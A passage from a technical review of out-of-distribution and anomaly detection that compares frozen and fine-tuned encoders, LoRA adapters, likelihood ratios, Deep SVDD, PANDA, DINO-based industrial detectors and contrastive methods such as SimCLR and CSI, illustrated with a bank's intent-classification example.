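Uppaal and colleagues continued RoBERTa's pretraining on newsgroup posts before fine-tuning it. The frozen encoder had a Mahalanobis AUROC of 100% against RTE, which fell to 95.5% after one epoch of fine-tuning and 91.9% after ten. More than half of the drop came in the first epoch, too soon for early stopping to prevent it. Kumar and colleagues found a similar problem with accuracy. Even when they used the shifted test data to choose the stopping point and learning rate, fine-tuning reached 61.3%, against 67.1% for a head trained on frozen features.

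There may also be no single good place to stop. Fine-tuning helps with new classes, so a copy saved early enough to protect the detection of other domains may not yet separate new intents well. (Early stopping has a different purpose when there are no labels, where it guards against feature collapse.)

Training only the head avoids the problem because the encoder's features don't change, but the model classifies less accurately. In Uppaal and colleagues' experiments, a head on frozen RoBERTa reached 61% accuracy after 100 epochs, while full fine-tuning reached 86% in ten. But the loss was only about 2 points on average for Kumar and colleagues' image encoders. The bank can measure its own loss by training a head on the features it has already stored and comparing it with a fine-tuned model. If the head classifies nearly as well, the bank can keep the encoder frozen.

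### Running two encoders

If accuracy requires fine-tuning, the bank can keep the frozen encoder as well. The frozen encoder decides whether to accept a question, and the fine-tuned one identifies the intent. Detection is then exactly as good as it was before fine-tuning, so the frozen encoder will still miss any new intents it missed before. This setup requires a second encoder in memory and a second pass for each question.

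The bank could cover both kinds of OOD input by fitting a detector to each encoder and rejecting a question if either detector flags it. If each threshold is set to reject 2.5% of supported questions, the two detectors together will reject at most 5% of them.

Chen and colleagues' GNOME averages the two scores instead. Let M_pre(x) and M_ft(x) be the Mahalanobis distances in the frozen and fine-tuned encoders. Their scales differ, so GNOME first standardises each distance, using its mean m and standard deviation s on held-out ID data:

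G(x) = ½ [ (M_pre(x) − m_pre)/s_pre + (M_ft(x) − m_ft)/s_ft ]

Suppose the sports question is 6 standard deviations above the mean in the frozen encoder and at the mean in the fine-tuned one, and the mortgage question is the reverse. Averaging gives both a score of 3. But a question that is 3 standard deviations above the mean in one encoder and 1 below it in the other scores only 1, so averaging can obscure a moderately clear sign that a question is out of distribution.

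Across the eight tests, GNOME had an average FPR95 of 36.5%, against 50.3% for the frozen encoder and 57.4% for the fine-tuned one. Combining two fine-tuned encoders gave 56.1%, so the gain came from the difference between the encoders and not just from using two. On CLINC150, GNOME had an FPR95 of 14.9%, close to the fine-tuned encoder's 12.3% and far below the frozen encoder's 73.3%.

GNOME also worked well when the OOD texts came from a different task. Such texts are closer to the bank's sports question than long film reviews are. GNOME's FPR95 was 13.0%, compared with 17.9% for the frozen encoder and 32.3% for the fine-tuned one.

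Combining the frozen and fine-tuned encoders is less useful when the frozen encoder is weak. With BERT in place of RoBERTa, FPR95 on new sources was 60.6% for the frozen encoder alone and 65.4% for GNOME. In one test on toxic comments, even frozen RoBERTa missed 73.7% of the OOD texts, and adding the fine-tuned encoder raised this to 85.9%.

### Low-rank adapters

LoRA fine-tunes a model without changing its pretrained weights. For each chosen weight matrix W₀, it trains two thin matrices, A and B, so that the layer computes W₀x + BAx. In a layer with 4,096 inputs and outputs, A and B at rank 16 have about 131,000 weights in total, compared with 16.8 million in W₀. Removing the BAx terms restores the original model.

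*How Good Are LLMs at Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (Liu, Zhan and colleagues, 2023) tested frozen LLaMA language models with 7 to 65 billion parameters, and also tested the smallest after fine-tuning it with LoRA. One test used half of CLINC150's banking intents as ID data and the other half as OOD data, so requests about transfers might be ID and requests about balances OOD. The results below use a score based on the angles between feature vectors.

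| Model | New banking intents, AUROC | New banking intents, FPR95 | Newsgroups vs other datasets, FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B, frozen | 0.891 | 58.7% | 0.0% |
| LLaMA-65B, frozen | 0.956 | 20.0% | 0.0% |
| LLaMA-7B with LoRA | 0.964 | 14.7% | 0.7% |

Adding an adapter therefore helped the small model more than giving it nine times as many parameters would have, and it barely reduced the model's ability to detect other domains. RoBERTa's detection performance had dropped far more on similar newsgroup tests.

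The adapter may not fully explain the result. Liu and colleagues trained LLaMA to write the name of the class, using its existing output layer. When they replaced that layer with a new classifier, detection on film reviews was worse and deteriorated more as training continued. This fits Kumar and colleagues' explanation, since a new classifier starts random, while the existing output layer already connects features to words such as "positive". Liu and colleagues did not test that explanation, but a bank that fine-tunes a language model still has good reason to train it to write the intent's name.

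The choice of score mattered when examples were scarce. With one training example per banking intent, the Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 0.5, because a single example gives no estimate of the spread within an intent. The angle-based score reached 0.905. Angles are much less informative for RoBERTa, where the average cosine similarity between two CLINC150 questions is 0.999, compared with 0.473 for LLaMA-7B. On film reviews, compressing the frozen model's weights to 8 bits lowered the angle-based score's AUROC from 0.990 to 0.960, while using 16 bits barely lowered it.

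Adapters don't guarantee good detection. In *EulerLoRA* (2026), a model with one ordinary LoRA adapter, trained on CIFAR-10, had an FPR95 of 49.3% on house numbers. Using two ordinary adapters lowered this to about 45%. The paper's own method also uses two adapters, but randomly varies which of their ranks are active to produce a range of predictions for the same image. It lowered FPR95 to 37.4%, which is still poor for a far-OOD test that is usually easy.

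### Comparing a language model with its base

Fine-tuning a language model on supported questions makes such questions more probable under the model, and it should do much less for unrelated ones. The change in probability can therefore serve as an OOD score. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector*, use the likelihood ratio, here as a logarithm:

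log S(x) = log p_base(x) − log p_tuned(x)

Each likelihood is the product of the probabilities that the model gives to the successive tokens of x. A high ratio marks an anomaly.

Suppose a plain balance request has a log-likelihood of −25 under the base model and −10 after fine-tuning, so its log-ratio (base minus fine-tuned) is −15. A sports question goes from −30 to −32, a log-ratio of +2. A balance request full of slang goes from −60 to −42, a log-ratio of −18. The fine-tuned likelihood alone would rank the slang request as more anomalous than the sports question (−42 against −32). The log-ratio ranks them correctly because the base model also assigns the slang a low likelihood, and the subtraction removes that effect.

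Text length causes the same problem on real data. Short texts get high likelihoods whatever they are about, so with newsgroup posts as ID data and short film reviews as OOD data, likelihood alone from the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 had an AUROC of 0.008. The ratio had an AUROC of 1.000.

If the two models matched the true distributions of unsupported and supported questions, no score could do better than the ratio at a given rate of false alarms. In practice, the base model only roughly approximates the distribution of unsupported questions customers will ask. On CLINC150, the ratio had an AUROC of 0.917 and an FPR95 of 38.4%, while the method of Podolskiy and colleagues, a fine-tuned encoder that also uses intent labels, had 0.982 and 9.2%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that labels help more when there are 150 intents to learn from. On SNIPS, a set of voice commands with five supported intents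 in their test, the ratio had an AUROC of 0.993, against 0.978 for the labelled method. A frozen Qwen3-4B does nearly as well on CLINC150 without labels, so fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter model just to compute the ratio would probably not be worthwhile.

The ratio can also fail badly. Spam text messages often contain deliberate misspellings, which are improbable under the base model too. For these messages, the ratio had an AUROC of 0.866, worse than the 0.960 from likelihood alone. Short questions are a harder case for the bank. Zhang and colleagues tried to detect general yes-or-no questions with a model fine-tuned to solve mathematics problems. The ratio for the question alone had an AUROC of 0.130, so it ranked most pairs the wrong way round. Computing the ratio for the model's answer instead raised the AUROC to 0.614, which is still poor, and generating the answer adds a delay.

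Zhang and colleagues attribute the ratio's weaker performance with the mathematics model to the questions being short. But CLINC150's questions are also short, and the ratio worked fairly well on them. Another reason may be that the mathematics model had learned mainly to produce answers, whereas they fine-tuned the CLINC150 model on the supported questions themselves. A bank that wants to use the ratio should fine-tune its model on the questions it supports.

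Computing the ratio requires two passes through a large model. With LoRA, both passes can use the same stored weights, one with the adapter on and one with it off, so they need little extra memory.

### Reading the adapter's activations

A builder can also use the adapter's internal values as features. In the LoRA formula, Ax is a short vector with one entry per rank dimension, and its magnitude depends on how far the input extends along the directions the adapter has learned to respond to. *LoRAtorio* (2025), a study of combining several adapters, also relies on this relationship. Inputs nearly perpendicular to those directions give an Ax close to zero, so the adapted model's output stays close to the base model's. That similarity can indicate that the adapter doesn't fit the input.

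In *Beyond fine-tuning*, Salimbeni, Craighero and colleagues (2024) built a detector this way. They fine-tuned Llama2-7B on medical exam questions with rank-16 adapters on two matrices in each of its 32 layers. For each question, they collected Ax from every adapter, averaged it over the tokens, joined the results into one vector and computed a Mahalanobis distance. The table compares the AUROC of these features with that of the model's last layer.

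| OOD questions | Last layer | Adapter activations |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical knowledge | 0.428 | 0.814 |
| Anatomy | 0.312 | 0.733 |
| College biology | 0.774 | 0.890 |
| Professional law | 0.999 | 0.994 |

The adapters were much better for subjects close to medicine and about equal for law. However, the adapter features come from all 32 layers and the others from only one, so some of the gain may come from the extra layers. Switching to a better score, a relative Mahalanobis distance on the last layer with a second medical dataset as background, also recovered part of the gain and reached 0.730 on anatomy.

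Detecting a change of subject also barely helped predict the model's mistakes. On the near-OOD questions, the adapter-based distance separated wrong answers from right ones with an AUROC of only 0.523. A medical model may well be able to answer an anatomy question, so rejecting the question is not necessarily useful.

This approach requires access to the adapter while the model is running. Developers often merge BA into W₀ to make the model faster, after which Ax is no longer available. A bank that rents its model from a provider would need the provider to return Ax, which providers do not normally do.

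*LoRA-BAM* (Wu, Duan and colleagues, 2025) retested the method on a much smaller model, with half a billion parameters, fine-tuned on the same kind of medical questions. The retest found that AUROC had made the method look better than it would be in use. With the threshold set to accept 95% of ID questions, the Mahalanobis distance on adapter activations flagged only 25% of anatomy questions, 35% of nutrition questions and 49% of biology questions as OOD.

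Wu and colleagues' alternative groups the ID activations into clusters and draws a box around each, from the lowest to the highest value in every dimension. It then widens each box in proportion to its cluster's spread until the boxes together accept 95% of ID questions, and flags any question outside all of them. During fine-tuning, they also added a loss that keeps paraphrases of the same question close together. The method flagged 55% of anatomy, 91% of nutrition and 58% of biology questions, but only 3% of paraphrased medical ones.

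The extra loss seems essential, because without it the boxes rejected 9% of the paraphrases but only 22% of the anatomy questions. Each test set had 100 questions, so the exact percentages are uncertain. The paraphrase loss may be the most useful part for the bank, since customers often word the same request in different ways.

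## Adapting the encoder to unlabelled normal data

A bank that has only unlabelled logs can't train its encoder to classify intents. Factories are often in a similar position, with many photographs of good parts and none of the defects that will appear later. The ID data then form a single class, called normal, and everything else is an anomaly. Either can still fine-tune the encoder with a loss that needs no labels, but an encoder can minimise the most obvious such loss perfectly without being able to detect any anomalies.

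### The compactness loss and feature collapse

The compactness loss adds up the squared distances of the normal examples' features from a centre c:

L(φ) = Σᵢ ‖φ(xᵢ) − c‖²

The distance from c then serves as the anomaly score. The hope is that the encoder can bring normal examples together only by learning what they have in common, so that anomalies stay further out. But an encoder that outputs c for every input has a loss of 0, the lowest possible. This failure, called feature collapse, also gives every anomaly a distance of 0, so the AUROC is 0.5. Because the loss includes no anomalies, the builder can't tell from a falling loss whether the encoder is improving or collapsing.

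*Deep One-Class Classification* (Ruff, Vandermeulen et al., 2018) introduced Deep SVDD, which trains a network with this loss, and proved that collapse is easy to reach. If c is also trained, training can set all the network's weights to zero and c to the resulting output. If c is fixed, a single layer with bias terms is enough for collapse, because setting that layer's weights to zero makes its output depend only on its biases, and later layers can map this constant to c. A bounded activation function can play the same role as the bias terms, because large weights can push its output close to the bound for every input.

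Deep SVDD therefore fixes c at the network's average output before this training starts, removes all bias terms and uses unbounded activations such as ReLU. In a ReLU network without biases, doubling every input value doubles the output, so the output can't be the same non-zero c for all inputs. But anomalies can still end up almost as close to c as normal examples. The restrictions also rule out most pretrained encoders, which have bias terms. *OneFlow* (2020) points out that removing biases may also produce worse features.

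### Deep SVDD and whitening

Ruff and colleagues tested Deep SVDD on one-class CIFAR-10. They trained on the 5,000 images of one class, treated the other nine classes as anomalies, and repeated this for each class. The network started from an autoencoder trained to compress and reconstruct the same normal images. Deep SVDD's average AUROC was 64.8%, while a density estimate on compressed pixels reached 64.9%. On handwritten digits, Deep SVDD reached 94.8% and the density estimate 86.9%.

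In *PANDA*, Reiss, Cohen and colleagues (2020) tested how much Deep SVDD's training contributed on CIFAR-10. They kept the autoencoder's features but replaced the training with whitening, which rescales the features so that normal data vary equally in every direction. This gave 64.6%, about as good as training the network. The distance from the mean after whitening is the label-free Mahalanobis distance, which uses a matrix computed only once.

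Reiss and colleagues also restored the bias terms and found that detection got no worse. By contrast, *Simple and Effective Prevention of Mode Collapse in Deep One-Class Classification* (2020) reports that features collapse to a point without the restrictions, and adds regularisers that let the network keep its biases. The proofs show only that a collapsed solution exists. Whether training reaches it probably depends on the network and how long it is trained.

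### Why adaptation can help before it hurts

Reiss and colleagues' own method, PANDA, applies the compactness loss to an ordinary pretrained encoder and keeps its biases. They used a ResNet-152 pretrained on ImageNet, set the centre c to the average of its features on the normal images, and trained only the last two of its four blocks. An image's score is its average distance to the two nearest normal training images.

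A linear example shows how this can improve detection at first. Suppose c is the mean of the frozen normal features, and training changes only a linear layer on top of them, initialised to the identity. Each step shrinks deviations from c in every direction by a fraction proportional to the variance of the frozen normal features in that direction, so deviations shrink fastest in the directions where normal data vary most.

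In this example, normal features have variances of 4, 1 and 0.01 in three directions, and an anomaly has squared deviations of 4, 9 and 0.01. The anomaly stands out only in the second direction. The second checkpoint in the table has had eight times as much training as the first.

| Squared distance from c | Frozen | First checkpoint | Second checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal images, average | 5.01 | 0.451 | 0.0096 |
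| Anomaly | 13.01 | 3.394 | 0.0123 |
| Ratio of anomaly to normal | 2.6 | 7.5 | 1.3 |

Both distances fall throughout, but the ratio rises and then falls. Early training nearly removes the first direction, whose variation was masking the anomaly. Later training removes the second direction, and the anomaly looks normal in the direction that remains. Reiss and colleagues observed this pattern in a real network trained on one CIFAR-100 class, where AUROC rose and fell with the anomalies' relative distance. Whitening also reduces the influence of noisy directions, but it gives every direction the same variance, so it can't cause this kind of collapse.

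### Three remedies

The simplest remedy is to stop after a fixed amount of training. Reiss and colleagues trained on about 2,300 batches of 32 images for every dataset, which is 15 epochs on one-class CIFAR-10. The right number of batches may differ for another dataset, and a builder with no anomalies to test on cannot find it directly.

Sample-wise early stopping chooses a checkpoint separately for each input. The builder saves a copy of the encoder every five epochs. If d_t(x) is the distance of x from the normal data in checkpoint t, and s_t is the average distance for normal images, the score is

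S(x) = max_t d_t(x) / s_t

In the example, the first checkpoint gives the anomaly a score of 7.5, however long training continues. Reiss and colleagues calculated s_t from the distances between a held-out 10% of the normal images and the other 90%, so that training images would not match themselves. Taking the maximum also gives each normal input several chances to look unusual, so the builder should set the threshold with held-out normal inputs scored in the same way. Every saved checkpoint has to process each new input, although the checkpoints can share the blocks that training left unchanged.

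Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) adds a penalty for changing weights that mattered in pretraining:

L(θ) = Σᵢ ‖φ(xᵢ) − c‖² + (λ/2) Σⱼ Fⱼ (θⱼ − θⱼ⁰)²

Fⱼ = E[(∂L_pretrain / ∂θⱼ)²]

Here θⱼ⁰ is the pretrained value of weight j, and Fⱼ measures how sensitive the pretraining loss is to that weight. Reiss and colleagues set λ to 10,000. Moving a weight 0.1 away from its pretrained value then adds 0.5 to the penalty if Fⱼ is 0.01, but only 0.00005 if Fⱼ is 0.000001. With this penalty they could train for 7,800 batches on CIFAR-10 without collapse. When they penalised all weights equally, the results were similar to those of early stopping.

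EWC needs either a published estimate of F or some of the pretraining data and the pretraining loss to estimate it. Reiss and colleagues used 100 batches, and each encoder needs only one estimate.

### Adapted against frozen features

The table gives average AUROC for PANDA and for the same ResNet-152 kept frozen and scored with kNN. CIFAR-100 here has 20 broad classes, Fashion-MNIST contains small greyscale pictures of clothing, and DIOR contains objects cut from aerial photographs.

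| Dataset | Normal training images per class | Frozen | Fixed stopping | Sample-wise stopping | EWC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 5,000 | 92.5% | 96.2% | 95.9% | 96.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 2,500 | 94.1% | 94.8% | 94.6% | 94.1% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 6,000 | 94.5% | 95.4% | 95.5% | 95.6% |
| Cats vs dogs | 10,000 | 96.0% | 91.9% | 95.7% | 97.3% |
| DIOR | 649 | 93.0% | 95.4% | 95.6% | 94.3% |

On CIFAR-10, adaptation cut the share of misranked pairs from 7.5% to 3.8%. The gains elsewhere were smaller. Fixed stopping did better than EWC on CIFAR-100 and DIOR, but on cats and dogs it collapsed and scored 4.1 points below the frozen encoder. EWC never did worse than the frozen encoder, so it is the safest of the three for a builder with no anomalies to test on.

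The frozen encoder also worked on images unlike those in ImageNet. On DIOR, it beat the best method that learned from the normal images alone by almost 20 points (93.0% against 73.3%). It scored 94.1% on flowers, with 10 training images per class, and 95.3% on birds, with 30, and its lead on these was similar or larger. On white blood cells, with 59 images per class, it reached 87.4%, against 75.4% for the best alternative.

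Reiss and colleagues report results only for frozen encoders on these small datasets. They thought MVTec-AD, a set of photographs of industrial products and textures with about 242 normal training images per category, was too small for much adaptation with the compactness loss. A builder with a few dozen or a few hundred normal examples should therefore start with a frozen encoder.

### Improving the score instead of the encoder

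PANDA's frozen baseline made adaptation look more useful than it was. Whitening the frozen ResNet features raised AUROC on one-class CIFAR-10 from 92.5% to 94.6%, more than half the gain from adaptation. Fine-tuning only the last block gave 94.8%, only 0.2 points more than whitening.

Gui, Wu and Fan (2021), in *Constrained Adaptive Projection with Pretrained Features for Anomaly Detection*, did better still without any training. They used the same pretrained networks as PANDA and scored each image by the cosine similarity between its features and the average of its nearest normal features. This reached 96.6% on CIFAR-10 and 96.0% on CIFAR-100, compared with PANDA's 96.2% and 94.1%. PANDA remained ahead only on Fashion-MNIST, by 0.5 points. Cosine similarity ignores the length of the feature vectors, so the improvement may be the same one Müller and Hein got from normalisation.

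Gui and colleagues then trained a projection, a square matrix W that turns the frozen features z into ẑ = Wz. Let n̂ be a weighted average of the projected features of the nearest normal images, with weights that the model also learns. For each training image, the loss is

L = 1 − cos(ẑ, n̂) + λ [1 − cos(z, ẑ) + ‖z − ẑ‖²]

Although the loss pulls each image towards its own neighbours rather than a single centre, the features can still collapse. If W maps every vector to the same direction, all the cosines are 1 and the neighbour term is 0. The term weighted by λ prevents this by keeping the projected features close to the frozen ones.

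Without that constraint, AUROC on CIFAR-10 was 95.1%, lower than with no training. With it, the projection reached 97.0%, 0.4 points above the untrained version. The gains on the other three datasets were also 0.4 to 0.5 points. These gains may be slightly overstated, because Gui and colleagues chose λ and the number of neighbours by comparing AUROC on the benchmarks. A more flexible projection, with two layers and a ReLU between them, scored 96.4%, below the untrained version.

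Pulling features towards their neighbours may suit the bank better than pulling them towards one centre. *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (2020) points out that Deep SVDD amounts to clustering with a single cluster. The bank's logs mix 150 intents, and moving them all towards one centre could erase the differences that would also separate a new intent. PANDA's small gain on CIFAR-100 is consistent with this, since each broad class there combines several kinds of object, such as sharks, rays and trout. For text, the bank could instead continue training the encoder to predict hidden words or use a contrastive loss, since a constant encoder minimises neither objective.

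### DINOv2 and DINOv3 on industrial images

A scratch may cover only a tiny part of a photograph, so industrial detectors usually score each image patch separately and average the highest scores. The table compares two methods that train nothing with two that train an extra network but keep the encoder frozen. VisA contains 12 product categories and has subtler defects than MVTec-AD.

| Method | Normal training images | MVTec-AD, AUROC | VisA, AUROC |
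|---|---|---|---|
| SubspaceAD, no training | One per category | 97.1% | 93.2% |
| FoundAD, trained projector | One per category | 96.1% | 92.6% |
| RAD, no training | All | 99.6% | 97.5% |
| Dinomaly, trained decoder | All | 99.6% | 98.7% |

*SubspaceAD* (Lendering, Akdag and Bondarev, 2026) rotates the one normal image 30 times and collects patch features from the largest DINOv2 encoder. It finds the main directions that account for 99% of the variance in these features, then scores a patch by the squared length of the part of its feature vector that lies outside those directions. With four normal images on VisA, averaging seven middle layers gave an AUROC of 94.1%, compared with 89.3% for the last layer alone.

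Zhai, Zhou and colleagues (2025) introduced FoundAD in *Foundation Visual Encoders Are Secretly Few-Shot Anomaly Detectors*. FoundAD creates artificial defects by pasting pieces into normal images, then trains a projector on frozen DINOv3 features to turn the features of the damaged image back into those of the original. A patch's anomaly score is how much the projector changes its features. FoundAD's results were slightly lower than SubspaceAD's, but it used a smaller encoder and one model for all categories, so they don't show that training was harmful.

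*Is Training Necessary for Anomaly Detection?* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces RAD, which stores the frozen DINOv3 features of all normal images. For a new image, RAD retrieves the most similar normal images and compares each patch with patches near the same position in them. Dinomaly instead removes some information from the encoder's features, trains a decoder to reconstruct the originals, and treats a large reconstruction error as a sign of a defect. Reconstruction can fail in the opposite way to the compactness loss, because a decoder that copies its input also reconstructs defects perfectly, so every error is 0.

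With all the normal data, RAD and Dinomaly performed equally well on MVTec-AD. Dinomaly was better on VisA, where RAD misranked nearly twice as many pairs. RAD was better on Real-IAD, a set of about 150,000 production images, scoring 92.0% against Dinomaly's 89.3%. RAD also needed less data, reaching 95.4% with only 5% of MVTec-AD's normal images, while Dinomaly reached 90.5% with the same share.

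Zhang and colleagues also proved that, under certain smoothness conditions, a score that is 0 on every stored normal feature cannot exceed the distance to the nearest one. Nearest-neighbour distance may still not detect anomalies better, because it may give higher scores to normal inputs as well. Dinomaly's result on VisA shows that a trained decoder can rank images better.

These four methods all keep DINOv2 or DINOv3 frozen, so their results show that a frozen encoder can detect defects well, but not whether fine-tuning like PANDA's would improve detection. *ADPretrain* (2025) comes closer to testing this by comparing original DINOv2 features with features pretrained further for anomaly detection in general. The table gives the AUROC it reports for PatchCore, which uses nearest-neighbour distances between patches, and PaDiM, which fits a Gaussian distribution at each image position.

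| Encoder and test | PatchCore, original | PatchCore, further pretrained | PaDiM, original | PaDiM, further pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-B, VisA | 82.8% | 92.9% | 91.7% | 93.1% |
| DINOv2-B, MVTec-AD | 95.5% | 99.0% | 95.6% | 95.9% |
| DINOv2-L, MVTec-AD | 97.6% | 99.0% | 98.7% | 98.6% |

On VisA, the features from further pretraining improved PatchCore by 10.1 points, but switching from PatchCore to PaDiM on the original features gained 8.9 points. With the better of the two detectors for each set of features, further pretraining adds only 1.4 points. On MVTec-AD, the gain in the same comparison is 3.4 points with the base encoder and 0.3 with the large one. A stronger encoder and a suitable score can therefore provide most of the benefit of further pretraining.

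*AD-DINOv3* (2025) argues that pretrained features often separate defects only weakly from normal regions, and trains small adapters on frozen encoders to correct this. But it addresses zero-shot detection, in which the detector has no normal images of the product. SubspaceAD's results suggest that a detector with even one normal image can pick up much of the difference between defects and normal regions without changes to the encoder.

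Frozen encoders are also convenient when products change, because updating the weights for a new product can make the encoder forget earlier ones. *Rethinking Continual Anomaly Detection on the Edge* (2026) uses a frozen DINOv3 with 21 million parameters for this reason. With a frozen encoder, the factory only has to add the new product's features. Storage can grow quickly when a detector keeps features for every patch, but a selected subset may be enough. *ProCon* (2026), another training-free detector, keeps 5% of the patch features for MVTec-AD and VisA and 1% for Real-IAD.

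### Medical images

*Anomaly Detection by Clustering DINO Embeddings using a Dirichlet Process Mixture* (2025) got competitive results on medical scans without adapting the encoder, although these scans differ more from the photographs used in pretraining and might be expected to benefit more from adaptation. It fitted a mixture of clusters to DINOv2 features, and its best AUROC was 96.2% on brain scans, 95.7% on liver scans and 90.2% on retinal scans. Normalising the features raised the AUROC of its likelihood score by 2.6, 1.0 and 3.4 points respectively, so results on medical scans also depend on how the score is computed.

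*Knowledge-Guided Distributional Prompt Learning with Visual Hierarchy for Zero-Shot Anomaly Detection* (October 2026) compared ways of training a detector's text encoder. On industrial images, full fine-tuning lowered image-level AUROC from 93.6% to 92.7%, and LoRA lowered it to 92.0%. On medical images, however, fine-tuning generally improved some measures of how well the detector located the anomaly. Training only the normalisation layers and the final projection worked best overall in both domains. This is indirect evidence about image encoders, but it suggests trying a small change before full fine-tuning.

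## Training the encoder by contrast, without labels

Unlike the compactness loss, a contrastive loss also pushes some features apart, so feature collapse does not minimise it. The contrastive loss needs no class labels if the encoder learns to match two altered copies of the same image and distinguish them from copies of other images.

### The SimCLR loss

Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020) introduced the best-known version, SimCLR, in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*. For each of the N images in a batch, SimCLR makes two random views by cropping the image, distorting its colours and blurring it. The encoder computes features for all 2N views, and a small projector turns each feature vector into a vector h. If views i and j come from the same image, the loss for i is

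ℓ(i, j) = −log [ exp(cos(hᵢ, hⱼ)/τ) / Σ_{k≠i} exp(cos(hᵢ, hₖ)/τ) ]

This is the supervised contrastive loss with each image as its own class. View j is the positive, and the other 2(N − 1) views are negatives.

Suppose a batch holds photographs of a cat, a dog and a truck, with two views of each, and τ is 0.5. The first cat view has a cosine similarity of 0.9 to the second cat view, 0.5 to both dog views and 0.1 to both truck views. Its loss is −log[6.05/(6.05 + 5.44 + 2.44)], or 0.83. If training lowers its similarity to the dog views to 0.1, the loss falls to 0.59. If the encoder collapses and maps all six views to the same vector, the fraction is 1/5 and the loss rises to 1.61.

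The encoder learns to ignore whatever differs between two views of the same image, so the choice of alterations matters. Crops of one photograph usually have similar colours, so without colour distortion the encoder could match them by colour alone. But a factory that needs to find discoloured parts should probably leave colour distortion out, because it trains the encoder to ignore discolouration.

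### Why telling images apart can help detection

To find an image's partner among thousands of other views, the encoder has to represent many details, including some that the labels don't cover. Li and colleagues' classifier of aeroplanes, cats and trucks did not need to represent what separates cats from dogs. An encoder that learns to tell one cat from another may represent the shape of the ears and muzzle, which also differs between cats and dogs.

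*SSD* (Sehwag, Chiang and Mittal, 2021) trained a ResNet-50 from scratch with the SimCLR loss and scored images by a label-free Mahalanobis distance. With CIFAR-10 as ID data and CIFAR-100 as OOD data, its AUROC was 90.6%, the same as for a network trained with labels and scored by a Mahalanobis distance. With the datasets swapped, which is the harder task, SSD's AUROC was 69.6% and the supervised network's was 55.3%.

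The second comparison favors SSD because Mahalanobis distance worked poorly with the supervised network. With maximum softmax probability, a supervised classifier reached 78.0% on the same test. SSD also did worse than chance on ImageNet-O, a set of images from classes outside ImageNet, with an AUROC of 45.2% compared with 75.5% for the supervised network.

Unlabelled data are easy to obtain, however, and SSD improved when given more. On STL-10, another set of photographs in ten classes, adding 10,000 unlabelled images to the original 5,000 raised AUROC against CIFAR-100 from 94.7% to 99.4%.

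Contrastive training is less suitable when all the normal data belong to one class. Sohn, Li and colleagues (2020) give two reasons in *Learning and Evaluating Representations for Deep One-class Classification*. The loss pushes normal images apart, although a detector needs them close together. With enough negatives, the loss is also lowest when the normal images are spread evenly over the whole sphere of directions, so every anomaly has a normal image nearby. When Sehwag and colleagues applied SSD to one-class CIFAR-10, they had to add a term that pulled features towards their mean, and they reached an AUROC of 90.0%.

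As a remedy, Sohn and colleagues used smaller batches and added rotated copies of the normal images, treating each copy as a separate image. The encoder then has to keep upright images apart from rotated ones, so the upright images occupy less of the sphere. On one-class CIFAR-10, adding the rotated copies raised AUROC from 89.0% to 92.5%.

### CSI

Tack, Mo and colleagues (2020) developed the same idea further in *CSI*, short for "contrasting shifted instances". SimCLR normally treats altered copies as positives, but CSI rotates each image by 0°, 90°, 180° and 270° and treats the different orientations as negatives. A batch of three photographs becomes 12 images and 24 views. For one upright view of the cat, the only positive is the other upright view, and six of the 22 negatives show the same cat in other orientations.

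A linear layer on the encoder also learns to predict each view's rotation. The total loss is the contrastive loss plus this classifier's cross-entropy, with equal weight.

CSI's basic score multiplies the cosine similarity to the nearest training image by the length of the vector:

s(x) = maxₘ cos(h(x), h(xₘ)) · ‖h(x)‖

A higher score means a more normal image. An image with similarity 0.9 and length 20 scores 18, while one with similarity 0.8 and length 10 scores 8. Most of the gap comes from length, because the similarities are close. An anomaly with similarity 0.8 and length 25 would score 20 and be rated more normal than the first image.

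The full score repeats this for all four rotations, comparing each with training images in the same orientation, and adds the rotation classifier's output for the correct rotation. Tack and colleagues also averaged over random crops and colour changes. Using 40 altered copies of each test image instead of 4 raised AUROC on one-class CIFAR-10 from 92.2% to 94.1%, so the best results require dozens of passes through the encoder. Storage is less of a problem, because replacing the training images with 1% as many cluster centres lowered AUROC by about 0.1 points.

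### Why length carries information

Draganov, Vadgama and colleagues (2025) explain in *On the Importance of Embedding Norms in Self-Supervised Learning* why an embedding vector's length is informative even though cosine similarity ignores it. Only the vector's direction affects the loss, so each gradient step is perpendicular to the vector, and a perpendicular step always makes a vector longer. For example, a vector of length 3 that moves 4 units sideways ends up with length 5. Training most often updates the directions that many images share, so familiar images get longer vectors than unfamiliar ones.

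Draganov and colleagues found this pattern in encoders trained on CIFAR-10. New CIFAR-10 images had slightly shorter vectors than the training images, and CIFAR-100 images had much shorter ones. In Tack and colleagues' tests on one-class CIFAR-10, vector length alone detected anomalies better than similarity alone (92.7% against 90.1%), and multiplying the two gave 93.3%.

In a simulation by Draganov and colleagues, rare classes also got shorter vectors than common ones. A bank that used vector length as a score might therefore reject supported questions about losing a card abroad because few customers ask them. Length also doesn't work for every encoder. Müller and Hein found that it caused errors in Mahalanobis detectors built on ImageNet classifiers, which are trained with a different loss.

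### What CSI gained, and from which transformations

Before CSI, the best one-class methods trained a network to recognise rotations and other transformations, and flagged an image as an anomaly if the network did badly on it. CSI raised average AUROC from 90.1% to 94.3% on CIFAR-10, from 79.8% to 89.6% on the 20 broad classes of CIFAR-100, and from 85.7% to 91.6% on ImageNet-30, a set of 30 ImageNet classes.

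CSI performs worse on some pairs of classes than its averages suggest. It detected dogs with an AUROC of only 67.0% when cats were the normal class, compared with 90.3% for detecting cats when dogs were the normal class. A builder who knows which anomalies matter most should test those separately.

Tack and colleagues compared six transformations on one-class CIFAR-10, using each first as an extra positive and then as a negative. Plain SimCLR, which uses none of them, scored 87.9%. The second column gives plain SimCLR's AUROC for separating transformed images from the originals.

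| Transformation | Separation from originals | AUROC as a positive | AUROC as a negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge filter | 69.2% | 85.0% | 88.3% |
| Noise | 74.4% | 85.5% | 89.3% |
| Blur | 76.0% | 88.0% | 89.2% |
| Blanking out a patch | 79.5% | 84.3% | 88.5% |
| Shuffling parts of the image | 83.8% | 73.1% | 90.7% |
| Rotation | 85.2% | 76.5% | 94.3% |

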